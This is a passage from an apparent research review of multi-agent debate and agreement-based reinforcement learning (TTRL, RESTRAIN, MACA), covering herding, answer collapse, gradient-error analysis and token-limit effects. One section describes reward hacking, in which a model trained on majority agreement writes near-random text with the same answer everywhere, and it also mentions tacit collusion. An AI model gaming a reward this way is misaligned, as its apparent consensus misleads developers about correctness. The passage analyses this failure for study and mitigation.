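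Li, Liu and Yuen report better results for debate. Their teams, each made up of three copies of a model, revised their answers three times and lost a right majority in 253 of 6,925 debates. In the 6,525 debates with models that the researchers ran themselves, keeping the first vote would have saved 251 right majorities but forfeited 804 corrections, so debate raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over the vote. How often agents changed their answers was a poor guide to how many right majorities they lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised at almost the same rate, but Claude teams lost 2.2% of their right majorities and Llama teams lost 8.5%.

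But that comparison is with the first vote, not with a second attempt at the question. In a follow-up with 12 settings, debate beat private revision by 1.4 to 4.8 points when a tied vote counted as wrong. When ties earned the credit a random draw would give them, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of the benefit therefore came from settling ties. With the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b at low effort, debate added 81 correct answers on 2,000 questions. Of these, 35 were the net gain from corrections after subtracting losses, and 46 came from teams that had started without a majority. Agreement has some value here, but a team can settle a tie without weighing any arguments.

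### Weaker peers, agreeable peers and promised payoffs

Teams of different models also lose right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran two rounds of debate with ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten teams scored lower after debate than in their initial vote, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, a broader test, a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%, while a team with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Each score comes from five samples of 100 questions, with standard errors of about one to four points, so the smaller changes may be noise.

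Agents in these teams were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to social influence, which is plausible, but question difficulty could also explain it. Questions that both peers get wrong tend to be hard, so an agent that got one right may have been lucky and might change its answer on any second attempt. The study had no condition in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

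Wynn and colleagues also tried to counter the effect by telling each agent in its prompt that it would receive a fixed payoff for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise its total payoff. Harmful changes did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. The prompt did not change the models' weights, so this is not evidence that training with a correctness reward would fail. It does suggest that agents abandoned right answers for some reason other than not being told that correctness mattered, perhaps because they could not tell which argument was right.

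*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often teams failed to agree unanimously on the right answer in debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. The failure rate was 31.7% on MMLU-Pro and 43.4% on CommonsenseQA for three copies of Qwen3-32B, and 36.6% and 49.4% for three copies of Llama-3.3-70B. A debate also counts as a failure if one agent keeps a wrong answer, so these are not rates of herding.

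GPT-5-mini scored how much each debater echoed the others without reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters gave up correct answers in a disagreement. Part of this correlation is built in, because the scoring criteria included changing an answer to match other agents.

Prompts that made agents more or less agreeable offer better evidence, because Yao and colleagues changed the behaviour themselves. The worst pairs usually consisted of two very agreeable agents. The best pairs were less agreeable overall, but often combined an independent agent with a more accommodating one. The effects were modest. The largest gap between the best and worst combination was 5.9 points, and the gap for two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA was 1.9. Training that only made agents stubborn would be a poor remedy for herding, because an agent that never yields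 cannot learn from a peer that is right.

### What training would have to change

The idealised model of Choi and colleagues describes what happens if agents do nothing but count. Let $S$ be the total of an agent's tally and $p$ the share of it on the right answer. The agent reads $n$ answers, including its own, and $c$ of them are right. Its new belief in the right answer is

$$p' = \frac{pS + c}{S + n}.$$

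The model assumes that these answers are right with an average probability of $p$, as when identical agents all read one another. The expected number of right answers is then $np$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If the tally is 6 to 4 in favour of the right answer and the agent reads five answers, it can expect three to be right, which makes the tally 9 to 6 and leaves its belief at 0.6.

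Agreement still rises in this model. If one answer comes up more often than expected by chance, every agent adds weight to it and becomes more likely to repeat it. As this happens, the agents' errors become correlated, so the vote loses its advantage.

The model describes real teams only roughly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents stayed at 79% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

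To improve on this, training has to give right answers more influence than wrong ones. If each right answer in the example counted double, the agent's expected belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.66. Choi and colleagues tried an extreme version, using the gold answers to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9% instead of 70.8%. This overstates what better judgement could achieve, since an agent that was right by luck in any round also kept its answer.

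*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that weighting answers by the agents' confidence would also raise expected belief, if confidence goes with correctness. Diverse first answers only improve the starting point. In untrained models, confidence may not go with correctness. Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in all of their teams, and debate made confidence a worse predictor of correctness.

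In the extension by Liu and colleagues, if an agent's own critique favours the right answer by a constant margin, its belief in that answer grows every round, but by less each time because the tally keeps growing. The total gain increases only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more correlated and the vote becomes less useful. This would explain why debates often improve early and then stall or decline.

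*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses a more optimistic theory alongside that of Choi and colleagues. This theory treats each response as evidence about the underlying problem, and debate can help if at least one agent's first response fits the truth better than any alternative. The two theories disagree mainly about whether agents use anything in a response besides its final answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o used little besides the final answer.

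Training with a correctness reward can teach that skill, because the reward favours agents that switch to right answers and keep them. An agreement reward also shifts the balance between answers, but towards whichever one is already common.

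## What happens when agreement is the only reward

The simplest team a developer can reward for agreement is a set of responses that one model gives to the same question, without discussion. Each response acts as an agent and differs from the others only through random sampling. Using the majority answer from the end of a debate instead would change the target answer but not the form of the reward.

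### Training on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies this reward to test questions without using their gold answers. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 responses to each question and take the most common answer as the target. They train the model with GRPO on 32 of those responses, rewarding the ones that match the target. The other 32 make the vote more reliable without increasing the compute needed for the update.

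The table gives the accuracy of single responses, in percent, before and after this training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Each benchmark had its own training run.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
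| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

The gains on mathematics are large for a method that gets no information about whether an answer is correct. When Zuo and colleagues trained the Qwen model on one benchmark, its scores on the others rose too. The gains are much smaller elsewhere. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) applied the method to BAGEL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, and measured an average relative gain of 0.59% over 17 benchmarks.

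### The dynamics on a single question

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and each response's reward is the share of the other responses that match it. A wrong response then receives 0.6 on average and a right one 0.4. The mean reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so the wrong answer has an advantage of $+0.08$ and the right answer one of $-0.12$.

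Let $p$ be the probability of the wrong answer. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, measure how far it is ahead. In one idealised form of training, each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta \times \text{reward}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The log-odds then change by

$$\eta\,[\,p - (1-p)\,] = \eta\,(2p-1),$$

which is positive whenever the wrong answer is ahead. With $\eta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability goes from 60% to 65%, 71%, 79%, 87% and 93% in five updates. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies the change by a further $2p(1-p)$, because it reinforces an answer only as often as the model samples it. That slows the movement but never reverses it. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same arithmetic would have taken it to 93%.

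Voting increases the average reward advantage of wrong responses over right ones from 0.20 to 0.54. In a group of 16 responses, the wrong answer wins the vote about 79% of the time, if ties are split evenly. Each response also counts as a vote for its own answer, so under TTRL's reward a wrong response receives 0.85 on average, while a right one receives 0.30.

Correct answers soon become rare. Once the probability of a correct answer has fallen to 7%, a third of 16-response groups contain none, and even a perfect verifier would have nothing to reward in them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this stage of training. It tracks the share of responses that give the leading answer and how often the majority answer has changed over recent steps, neither of which requires gold answers.

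Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let $y^*$ be the answer to question $x$ that the policy finds most probable, and let the reward be 1 for the most frequent answer in the sample and 0 for every other. Gradient ascent on the training objective then drives $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ to 1. This concentration of nearly all the probability on one answer is called collapse. If $y^*$ is wrong, the reward still rises as the model becomes certain of it.

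The proposition is slightly too strong, because the vote in a small group sometimes selects an answer other than $y^*$, and because the training objective penalizes drift from the original model, which keeps the limit below 1. The penalty makes little practical difference, however. If an answer is treated as a single choice, training with a penalty coefficient of $\lambda$ can still multiply the rewarded answer's odds by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is $e^{1000}$ at the usual coefficient of 0.001 in these experiments.

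Collapsing to a single answer on a question can raise accuracy. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. Concentrating the policy on its most probable answer raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%, though the model has learned nothing new about the question. This effect could account for much of TTRL's gain on mathematics. But a model that converges on its initially most probable answer to every question can do no better than its initial majority vote.

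### How much exploration prevents collapse

The usual remedy for collapse is exploration, an added term in training that stops the policy from settling on a single answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong it has to be. In their simplest model, a question has $n$ possible answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and a pull of strength $c$ draws the policy toward giving all of them equal probability. The model's internal score for answer $i$, from which its probability is computed, changes at the rate

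$$z_i' = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big).$$

The first term is the policy gradient for agreement, which raises common answers. The second lowers them again.

If one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two terms balance when

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

Both boundaries come from this curve. It starts at $c = 1/n$, where all answers are equally likely, peaks at $c = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, where the leading answer has probability $1/2$, and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. Only collapsed policies are stable when $c$ is below $1/n$, and only the evenly spread policy is stable when $c$ is above $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$. Between these values both kinds are stable, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

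For ten answers the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.278. The formula gives these outcomes when the nine trailing answers start out equal:

| Exploration strength $c$ | Where the leading answer ends |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95%, however small its initial lead |
| 0.20 | 76% if it starts above 23.5%, otherwise 10% |
| 0.30 | 10%, like every other answer |

Collapse is easiest to prevent early. Keeping a leading answer from taking over requires a strength above 0.14 when the answer starts at 15%, but above 0.278 once it has reached half. The required strength is also higher under a majority vote than under the reward for matching other responses. With ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang compute boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 for the vote, against 0.0875 and 0.243 for the matching reward. The last two are slightly lower than in the formula because the group is finite. Raising the sampling temperature,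 which makes the model's choices more random, changes only the speed of collapse.

Under the average update, no amount of this kind of exploration can turn a right answer in the minority into the majority. The reward and the pull treat all answers alike, so two equally likely answers receive identical updates and stay equally likely. One answer can't overtake another without first becoming equally likely, so the order of the answers never changes. Exploration can affect whether the model settles on an answer and how firmly, but not which answer it settles on. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes between answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a tool to check popular answers before the model learns from them.

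A right answer that survives in the minority is still useful if something else can pick it out later. Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that half of the initial majorities were wrong. They sampled groups of $G = 8$ responses and added a bonus of $-c_b \ln(N/G)$ to the reward of any answer that $N$ responses gave. Close to collapse, a group typically has seven responses with the leading answer and one with another. The lone response loses 1 point by missing the majority but gains $c_b \ln 7$ more in bonus, so the bonus should prevent collapse when

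$$c_b > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)} = \frac{1}{\ln 7} \approx 0.51.$$

With the bonus at $c_b = 0.6$, at most 1.9% of the counted problems had collapsed after 200 steps in any of six runs, compared with 66% to 79% in the runs without a bonus. When the same bonus was added after GRPO had divided the rewards by their standard deviation, rather than before, 62% to 77% collapsed. In a nearly unanimous group the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it first makes the lone response's loss about three times larger but leaves the bonus unchanged.

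The next table shows how the bonus affected pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, and pass@32, the share of problems on which at least one of 32 responses is right.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | – |
| Majority reward alone | 0.481 | 0.561 |
| Majority reward with bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 |

The model trained with the bonus could still produce right answers to many more problems than the collapsed model, but it gave them hardly more often than before training. The collapsed model is therefore better for a user who takes the first response, and the model trained with the bonus is better only for a user who can check answers reliably. Hwang and Hwang had a second model score the reasoning in 32 responses and choose one. Both kinds of training made this method less accurate. It picked a right answer for 60.3% of problems with the untrained model, 56.9% after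 training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

TTRL can make a model more accurate than its initial majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a majority vote among 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 before TTRL and on 85.2% after it. Even single responses after TTRL were more accurate than the initial vote. This could not happen if the model only converged on its most common initial answer to each question.

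Their explanation is that an update combines many questions and changes weights that all of them share. Let $g_i$ be the direction in which question $i$ alone would push the weights. When the majority is right, the majority reward and the gold reward are identical and produce the same $g_i$. The two updates therefore differ by

$$E = \sum_{i:\ \text{majority wrong}} \big(g_i^{\text{maj}} - g_i^{\text{gold}}\big).$$

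How long this sum becomes depends on whether its terms point the same way. For $B$ vectors with typical length $s$ and average alignment $\bar\rho$ (0 if they share no direction, 1 if they are parallel),

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\big).$$

The length grows with the square root of $B$ when $\bar\rho = 0$, as in a random walk, but eventually in proportion to $B$ when $\bar\rho$ is positive. Wilson and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.022 between gold updates on questions whose majority was right. At that alignment, 256 vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 41, while 256 unrelated ones add up to 16. With 10,000 questions the lengths are 1,487 and 100. So even if every question contributed an error as large as its signal, the total error would be 39% of the total signal with 256 questions and 7% with 10,000, provided the errors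 were unrelated.

The errors from wrong majorities were almost unrelated to one another. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their average alignment was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. This makes sense if the model fails for different reasons on different questions. Training toward a wrong answer of 225 on one problem has little in common with training toward 17 on another, whereas right answers probably depend on shared habits such as careful algebra.

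Wilson and colleagues then compared the directions of whole updates on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They used the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two gold updates from separate sets of questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, since much of any update is specific to its questions. Majority updates agreed with gold updates almost as closely. After correction for this sampling noise, the cosine between the majority and gold directions was between 1.00 and 1.01 on every model, with 1 inside each margin of error. (An estimate of a cosine can exceed 1 by chance.)

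In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. To a first approximation, updating the model on the majority answers still raised its expected correctness on 82% of those questions, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

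The comparison excludes the hardest questions, where every response is wrong. The gold reward gives no direction to compare with on these questions, but the majority reward can still change the model. Wilson and colleagues could use only questions with both right and wrong responses, which left 164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

### Errors that share a direction

Errors stop cancelling when they have something in common. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions has a wrong majority. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and the alignment of the errors' sideways part, the part at right angles to the gold update, and let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same quantities for the gold directions. As the batch grows, the size of the sideways push relative to the gold update approaches

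$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

This limit does not depend on the batch size, so when $\rho_e$ is nonzero, adding more questions cannot remove the sideways push. If $\rho_e$ is zero, the push vanishes no matter how many votes are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues demonstrated the difference by corrupting the same share of gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They flipped rewards either at random or by a single rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine with the true gold direction.

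| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips do no lasting damage for a simple reason. If a reward $r$ is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

Subtracting the mean removes the constant, so flipping 20% of the rewards leaves an update that is on average 60% as long and points the same way. Under the length rule, every flipped reward pushes the model toward shorter responses, and when 31% of the rewards are flipped, the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

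On the same model, the majority reward disagreed with the gold reward on 7.5% of responses and had a cosine of 0.997. Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen response, which favours common answers on every question, gave a cosine of 0.961. Agreement is therefore a fairly safe reward as long as the model's mistakes are specific to each question. It should do worse where the model has a misconception that affects many questions, even with a team of copies, since they all share the misconception. Voters from different models might share fewer mistakes.

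The two kinds of training produced different results even though their directions were nearly identical. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward, on the same 256 questions at each step, and tested it on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training questions. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the majority reward and by 26.2 points with the gold reward. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority reward and to 84.5% with the gold reward. The majority reward therefore taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently, but did much less than the gold reward to make that answer correct.

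Training on the majority reward corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard test problems that the original model got wrong by majority vote, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as a fresh set of samples would have changed by chance. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. But wrong majorities were also growing within 20 steps. The gap between the majority reward and true accuracy on the training questions widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while it hardly changed when training used gold answers.

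A larger batch did not clearly close the gap between the two runs, which suggests that small errors add up over time. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine similarity of 0.03 between steps, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew a little faster than a random walk would. If that continued for hundreds of steps, errors that are harmless in any single update could become important.

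### When training collapses

Accuracy can collapse in longer runs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority reward, using 32 responses to each of 16 questions per step. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate tests matched that of training with gold answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with gold answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level gold training eventually reached, and then fell sharply while gold training kept improving. Training on MATH led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

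As accuracy fell, the model's reward and its distance from the original model suddenly jumped. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This policy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. A developer needs only a small set of held-out gold answers to tell when to stop training, the same check as for tacit collusion.

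Other experiments found the same pattern at different points in training. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), Yu, Su and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems, and accuracy collapsed after about 50 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in every combination of model and subject tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed on mathematics performed about as well as before on other tasks, perhaps because the damage was mostly confined to the final answer.

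These collapses are compatible with the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues measured. Their runs used the same base model as Yu and colleagues' but ended after 20 steps. In the majority run, the entropy (randomness) of the model's output had begun to rise sharply after step 15. Their result describes the direction of individual updates early in training and does not cover what happens after small errors have accumulated, or after the model has found a behaviour that earns agreement on every question.

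Hwang and Hwang's theory also leaves out the effect of training on other questions. It models how the answers to one question change when only that question's own reward acts on them. This is a fair description of training on one question at a time, but in a large and varied batch, the other questions cause nearly all of the change. The theory therefore explains why a question's own reward cannot correct a wrong majority by itself, and Wilson and colleagues explain how training on other questions can sometimes correct it.

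Because the model uses the same weights for every question, bad habits can spread between questions as easily as good ones. A shortcut such as giving the same answer everywhere pushes every question in the same direction, so its effects add up instead of cancelling. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this coupling between questions and derives a size threshold for it. That fits the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that small datasets prevent collapse. The finding would otherwise be surprising, because training on a small dataset repeatedly revisits the same wrong majorities. With few questions, the model can probably satisfy the reward by settling on its most frequent answer to each one, without needing a rule that covers them all.

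Yu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of training on agreement without its collapse. Their method, RESTRAIN, makes three changes to the majority reward:

1. Every answer in the sample serves as a possible target, with a weight that depends on its share of the votes. A right answer in the minority can therefore still receive some reward.
2. If no answer has at least three of the 16 votes, the method treats all the responses as wrong and makes them less probable.
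3. Questions on which the original model disagreed with itself count for less throughout training.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.0% accuracy over six benchmarks before training, 42.2% after TTRL, 51.0% after RESTRAIN and 51.4% after training with gold answers. RESTRAIN nearly matched gold training in large part because it scored higher on MMLU-STEM, one of the two science benchmarks (80.9% versus 73.7%). On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1% and gold training 49.0%. With a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% over all six benchmarks, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for gold training.

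Of the three changes, replacing the single majority target mattered most. When Yu and colleagues reversed it but kept the other two, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Giving all answers equal weight was even worse, because rare answers are usually wrong. Accuracy also dropped markedly when the vote threshold rose from three to five or the penalty doubled, so a developer would need some gold answers to choose these settings, even though the reward itself uses none.

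## Training on the majority answer reached after a debate

An agreement reward can take its target answer from a debate instead of a plain vote. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), in *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models*. They argue that an answer that wins a debate is a better training target than one that merely comes up often, because the agents have read one another's reasoning before settling on it. They revised the paper in January 2026 and gave it a new title that emphasises debate.

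### From a debate to training data

Three copies of one model debate each training question and revise their responses once. They write their reasoning in bullet points and their answers in a fixed format that a program can read. The program takes the most common revised answer as the target, or picks one at random if all three differ. It then puts the revised responses that give the target answer in a majority group and the rest in a minority group.

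The debates are finished before training starts, so the targets stay fixed while the model changes, but TTRL keeps recomputing the majority from the model it is training. Some of the long runs that rewarded agreement were ruined when the model learned to give the same answer to every question. With fixed targets, that answer would be wrong for nearly all the questions. The problem could return if the trained copies held new debates and learned from those. Samanta and colleagues tried such repeated cycles and found further gains, which shrank with each cycle.

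They compare four ways of training on the sorted responses. The simplest is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, which minimises $-\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, where $y^+$ is a majority response. It ignores the minority responses.

GRPO takes only the target answer from the debate. The model writes eight new responses, and each one that matches the target receives the agreement reward. This version of GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If five of the eight responses match, those five get an advantage of 0.375 and the other three get −0.625.

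The last two methods learn from the debate's own responses, good and bad. Both measure how far training has moved a response's probability from its value under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$u(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs a majority response $y^+$ with a minority response $y^-$ to the same question and minimises

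$$-\ln \sigma\big(u(y^+) - u(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At the start both values of $u$ are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the majority response becomes $e^{10}$ times as probable and the minority response $e^{10}$ times less probable, the loss drops to 0.13. Over 256 tokens, this change averages only about 4% per token. DPO therefore makes small adjustments to the whole text of a response, including its length and format as well as its final answer.

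Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. It minimises

$$-\lambda_+ \ln \sigma\big(u(y^+)\big) - \lambda_- \ln \sigma\big(-u(y^-)\big),$$

averaged over all majority and all minority responses, with the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ correcting for the larger number of majority responses.

The choice of method affects which debates are used for training. A unanimous debate has no minority response, so DPO cannot form a training pair from it. Only debates that ended with some disagreement, or in which an agent failed to give a readable answer, provide pairs.

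### Results with majority answers and gold answers

Samanta and colleagues used four models with two to eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory. They trained each on 1,500 questions from MATH, GSM8K or MathQA (a multiple-choice mathematics test) and tested it on 500 others. They limited responses to 256 tokens. The table shows the percentage of MATH questions for which the team's majority answer after a debate was correct. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

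| Model | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 32.4 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 46.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3B | 37.8 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4B | 44.4 | 45.5 | 49.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B | 32.8 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |

Over the three datasets, the best method for each model gained between 5.1 and 42.7 points. Imitation helped little and sometimes hurt, as when it lowered Llama-8B's team accuracy on GSM8K from 74.0% to 66.3%. DPO and KTO usually beat GRPO, although not for Phi-4B on MATH or MathQA. Single agents also improved, with DPO raising Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH from 22.9% to 46.0%. Yi, Mueller and Lee later pursued the same aim in *Latent Agents*, training one model to debate internally. The model matched or exceeded real debates with up to 93% fewer tokens.

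Training on gold answers gave almost no advantage over training on majority answers. With DPO, Llama-8B's team scored 61.8% on MATH with gold answers and 60.8% with majority answers. On GSM8K, majority answers did better, with 83.0% against 81.6% for gold. The largest gap favouring gold answers was 3.8 points, for GRPO on MATH. The paper claims at one point that the consensus signal outperforms gold answers, but these figures support only the claim that the two are roughly equal.

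That equality is surprising, because the majority was often wrong. In one comparison, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, as were 28.1% of the minority responses, which training makes less likely. Errors specific to each question may partly cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found for TTRL. Both gold and majority labels also train the model to finish its responses, because a response that hits the token limit before reaching an answer is wrong by the gold standard and cannot match the majority.

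### The effect of the 256-token limit

The scores before training suggest that unfinished responses were a serious problem. The Llama-8B team scored 32.8% on MATH, lower than the team of the smaller Llama-3B. Zuo and colleagues measured 48.6% for single responses from an 8B Llama model on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. For Qwen-2B, 82.8% of untrained responses on MATH hit the length limit.

Samanta and colleagues also took two models trained on all three mathematics datasets with a 256-token limit and tested them with a 512-token limit. The figures are percentages for single responses.

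| Model and test | 256 tokens: untrained | 256 tokens: trained | 512 tokens: untrained | 512 tokens: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 7.4 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 24.6 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 54.2 |

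On MATH, doubling the token limit to 512 helped both untrained models more than training did. For Llama-3B, the longer limit also reduced the gain from training, from 21.2 points to 6.4 on MATH, from 21.6 to 11.2 on MathQA, and from 10.8 to zero on GSM8K. Qwen-2B's gains persisted at 512 tokens, but that limit may still have been too short for the untrained model. With no limit, training on MATH raised its accuracy on MATH from 38.9% to 45.2%, while its accuracy on GSM8K went from 48.9% to 71.3%.

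Finishing in time seems to account for nearly all of the gain for Llama-3B on GSM8K, but rather little of it for Qwen-2B on the same test. Part of the remaining gain could come from the model settling on its most probable answers, since the agents sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes small models prone to random errors. The tests with longer responses measured single agents, so they don't show how much of the improvement in debates, such as Llama-8B's 26.9 points on MATH, would remain with longer responses.

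The paper's own breakdown instead attributes between 69% and 101% of each gain to better reasoning, and for Qwen-2B on MATH it attributes 0.0 points to responses that could now finish. But in the table above, extra room to respond was enough to raise the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 32.8%. These results are hard to reconcile, so the breakdown is best set aside.

Format also affected the results on unseen subjects. After training on mathematics, Qwen-2B's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 3.8% to 63.4%. Guessing would score 20% on that test, which has five options per question, so the untrained model was mostly failing to state an answer in the required form. The gain shrank from 59.6 points to 21.4 when a more lenient program read the answers. On GPQA, which has four options per question, Qwen-2B improved from 0.5% to about 17% and Llama-3B from 0.7% to 11.4%. Both scores were below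 the 25% expected from guessing, and both models reached only 23.7% with 512 tokens, so the result is poor evidence that scientific reasoning had improved. Llama-3B's rise from 53.0% to 64.0% on CommonsenseQA is more convincing, since format accounted for only about half of it.

Samanta and colleagues also report that a model's consistency and accuracy rise together, with correlations above 0.86 in every condition, and they treat consistency as a proxy for good reasoning. Unfinished responses lower both measures, which should inflate the correlation. The average correlation was indeed higher with the limit (0.975) than without it (0.915), but 0.915 is still high.

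### What lies behind the rise in unanimity

The paper describes the trained agents' agreement as "genuine consensus". Its evidence is a table of Qwen-2B's answers to 500 GSM8K questions before and after DPO training. The table counts questions by how many of the three agents gave the most common answer.

| Agents in agreement | Untrained: first answers | Untrained: after debate | Trained: first answers | Trained: after debate |
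|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readable answer | 205 | 69 | 55 | 3 |
| One | 181 | 228 | 184 | 99 |
| Two | 85 | 136 | 125 | 181 |
| All three | 29 | 67 | 136 | 217 |

After debate, unanimity rose from 13.4% of questions to 43.4%, and debates without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The paper describes 13.8% and 0.6% as shares of responses, but they count debates in which all three agents failed to give a readable answer. Individual failures must have been more common, because a debate with one or two unreadable responses appears in another row. These failures limit unanimity, which requires three readable answers. If 30% of responses were unreadable at random, at most $0.7^3$, or 34%, of debates could be unanimous, however well the agents reasoned.

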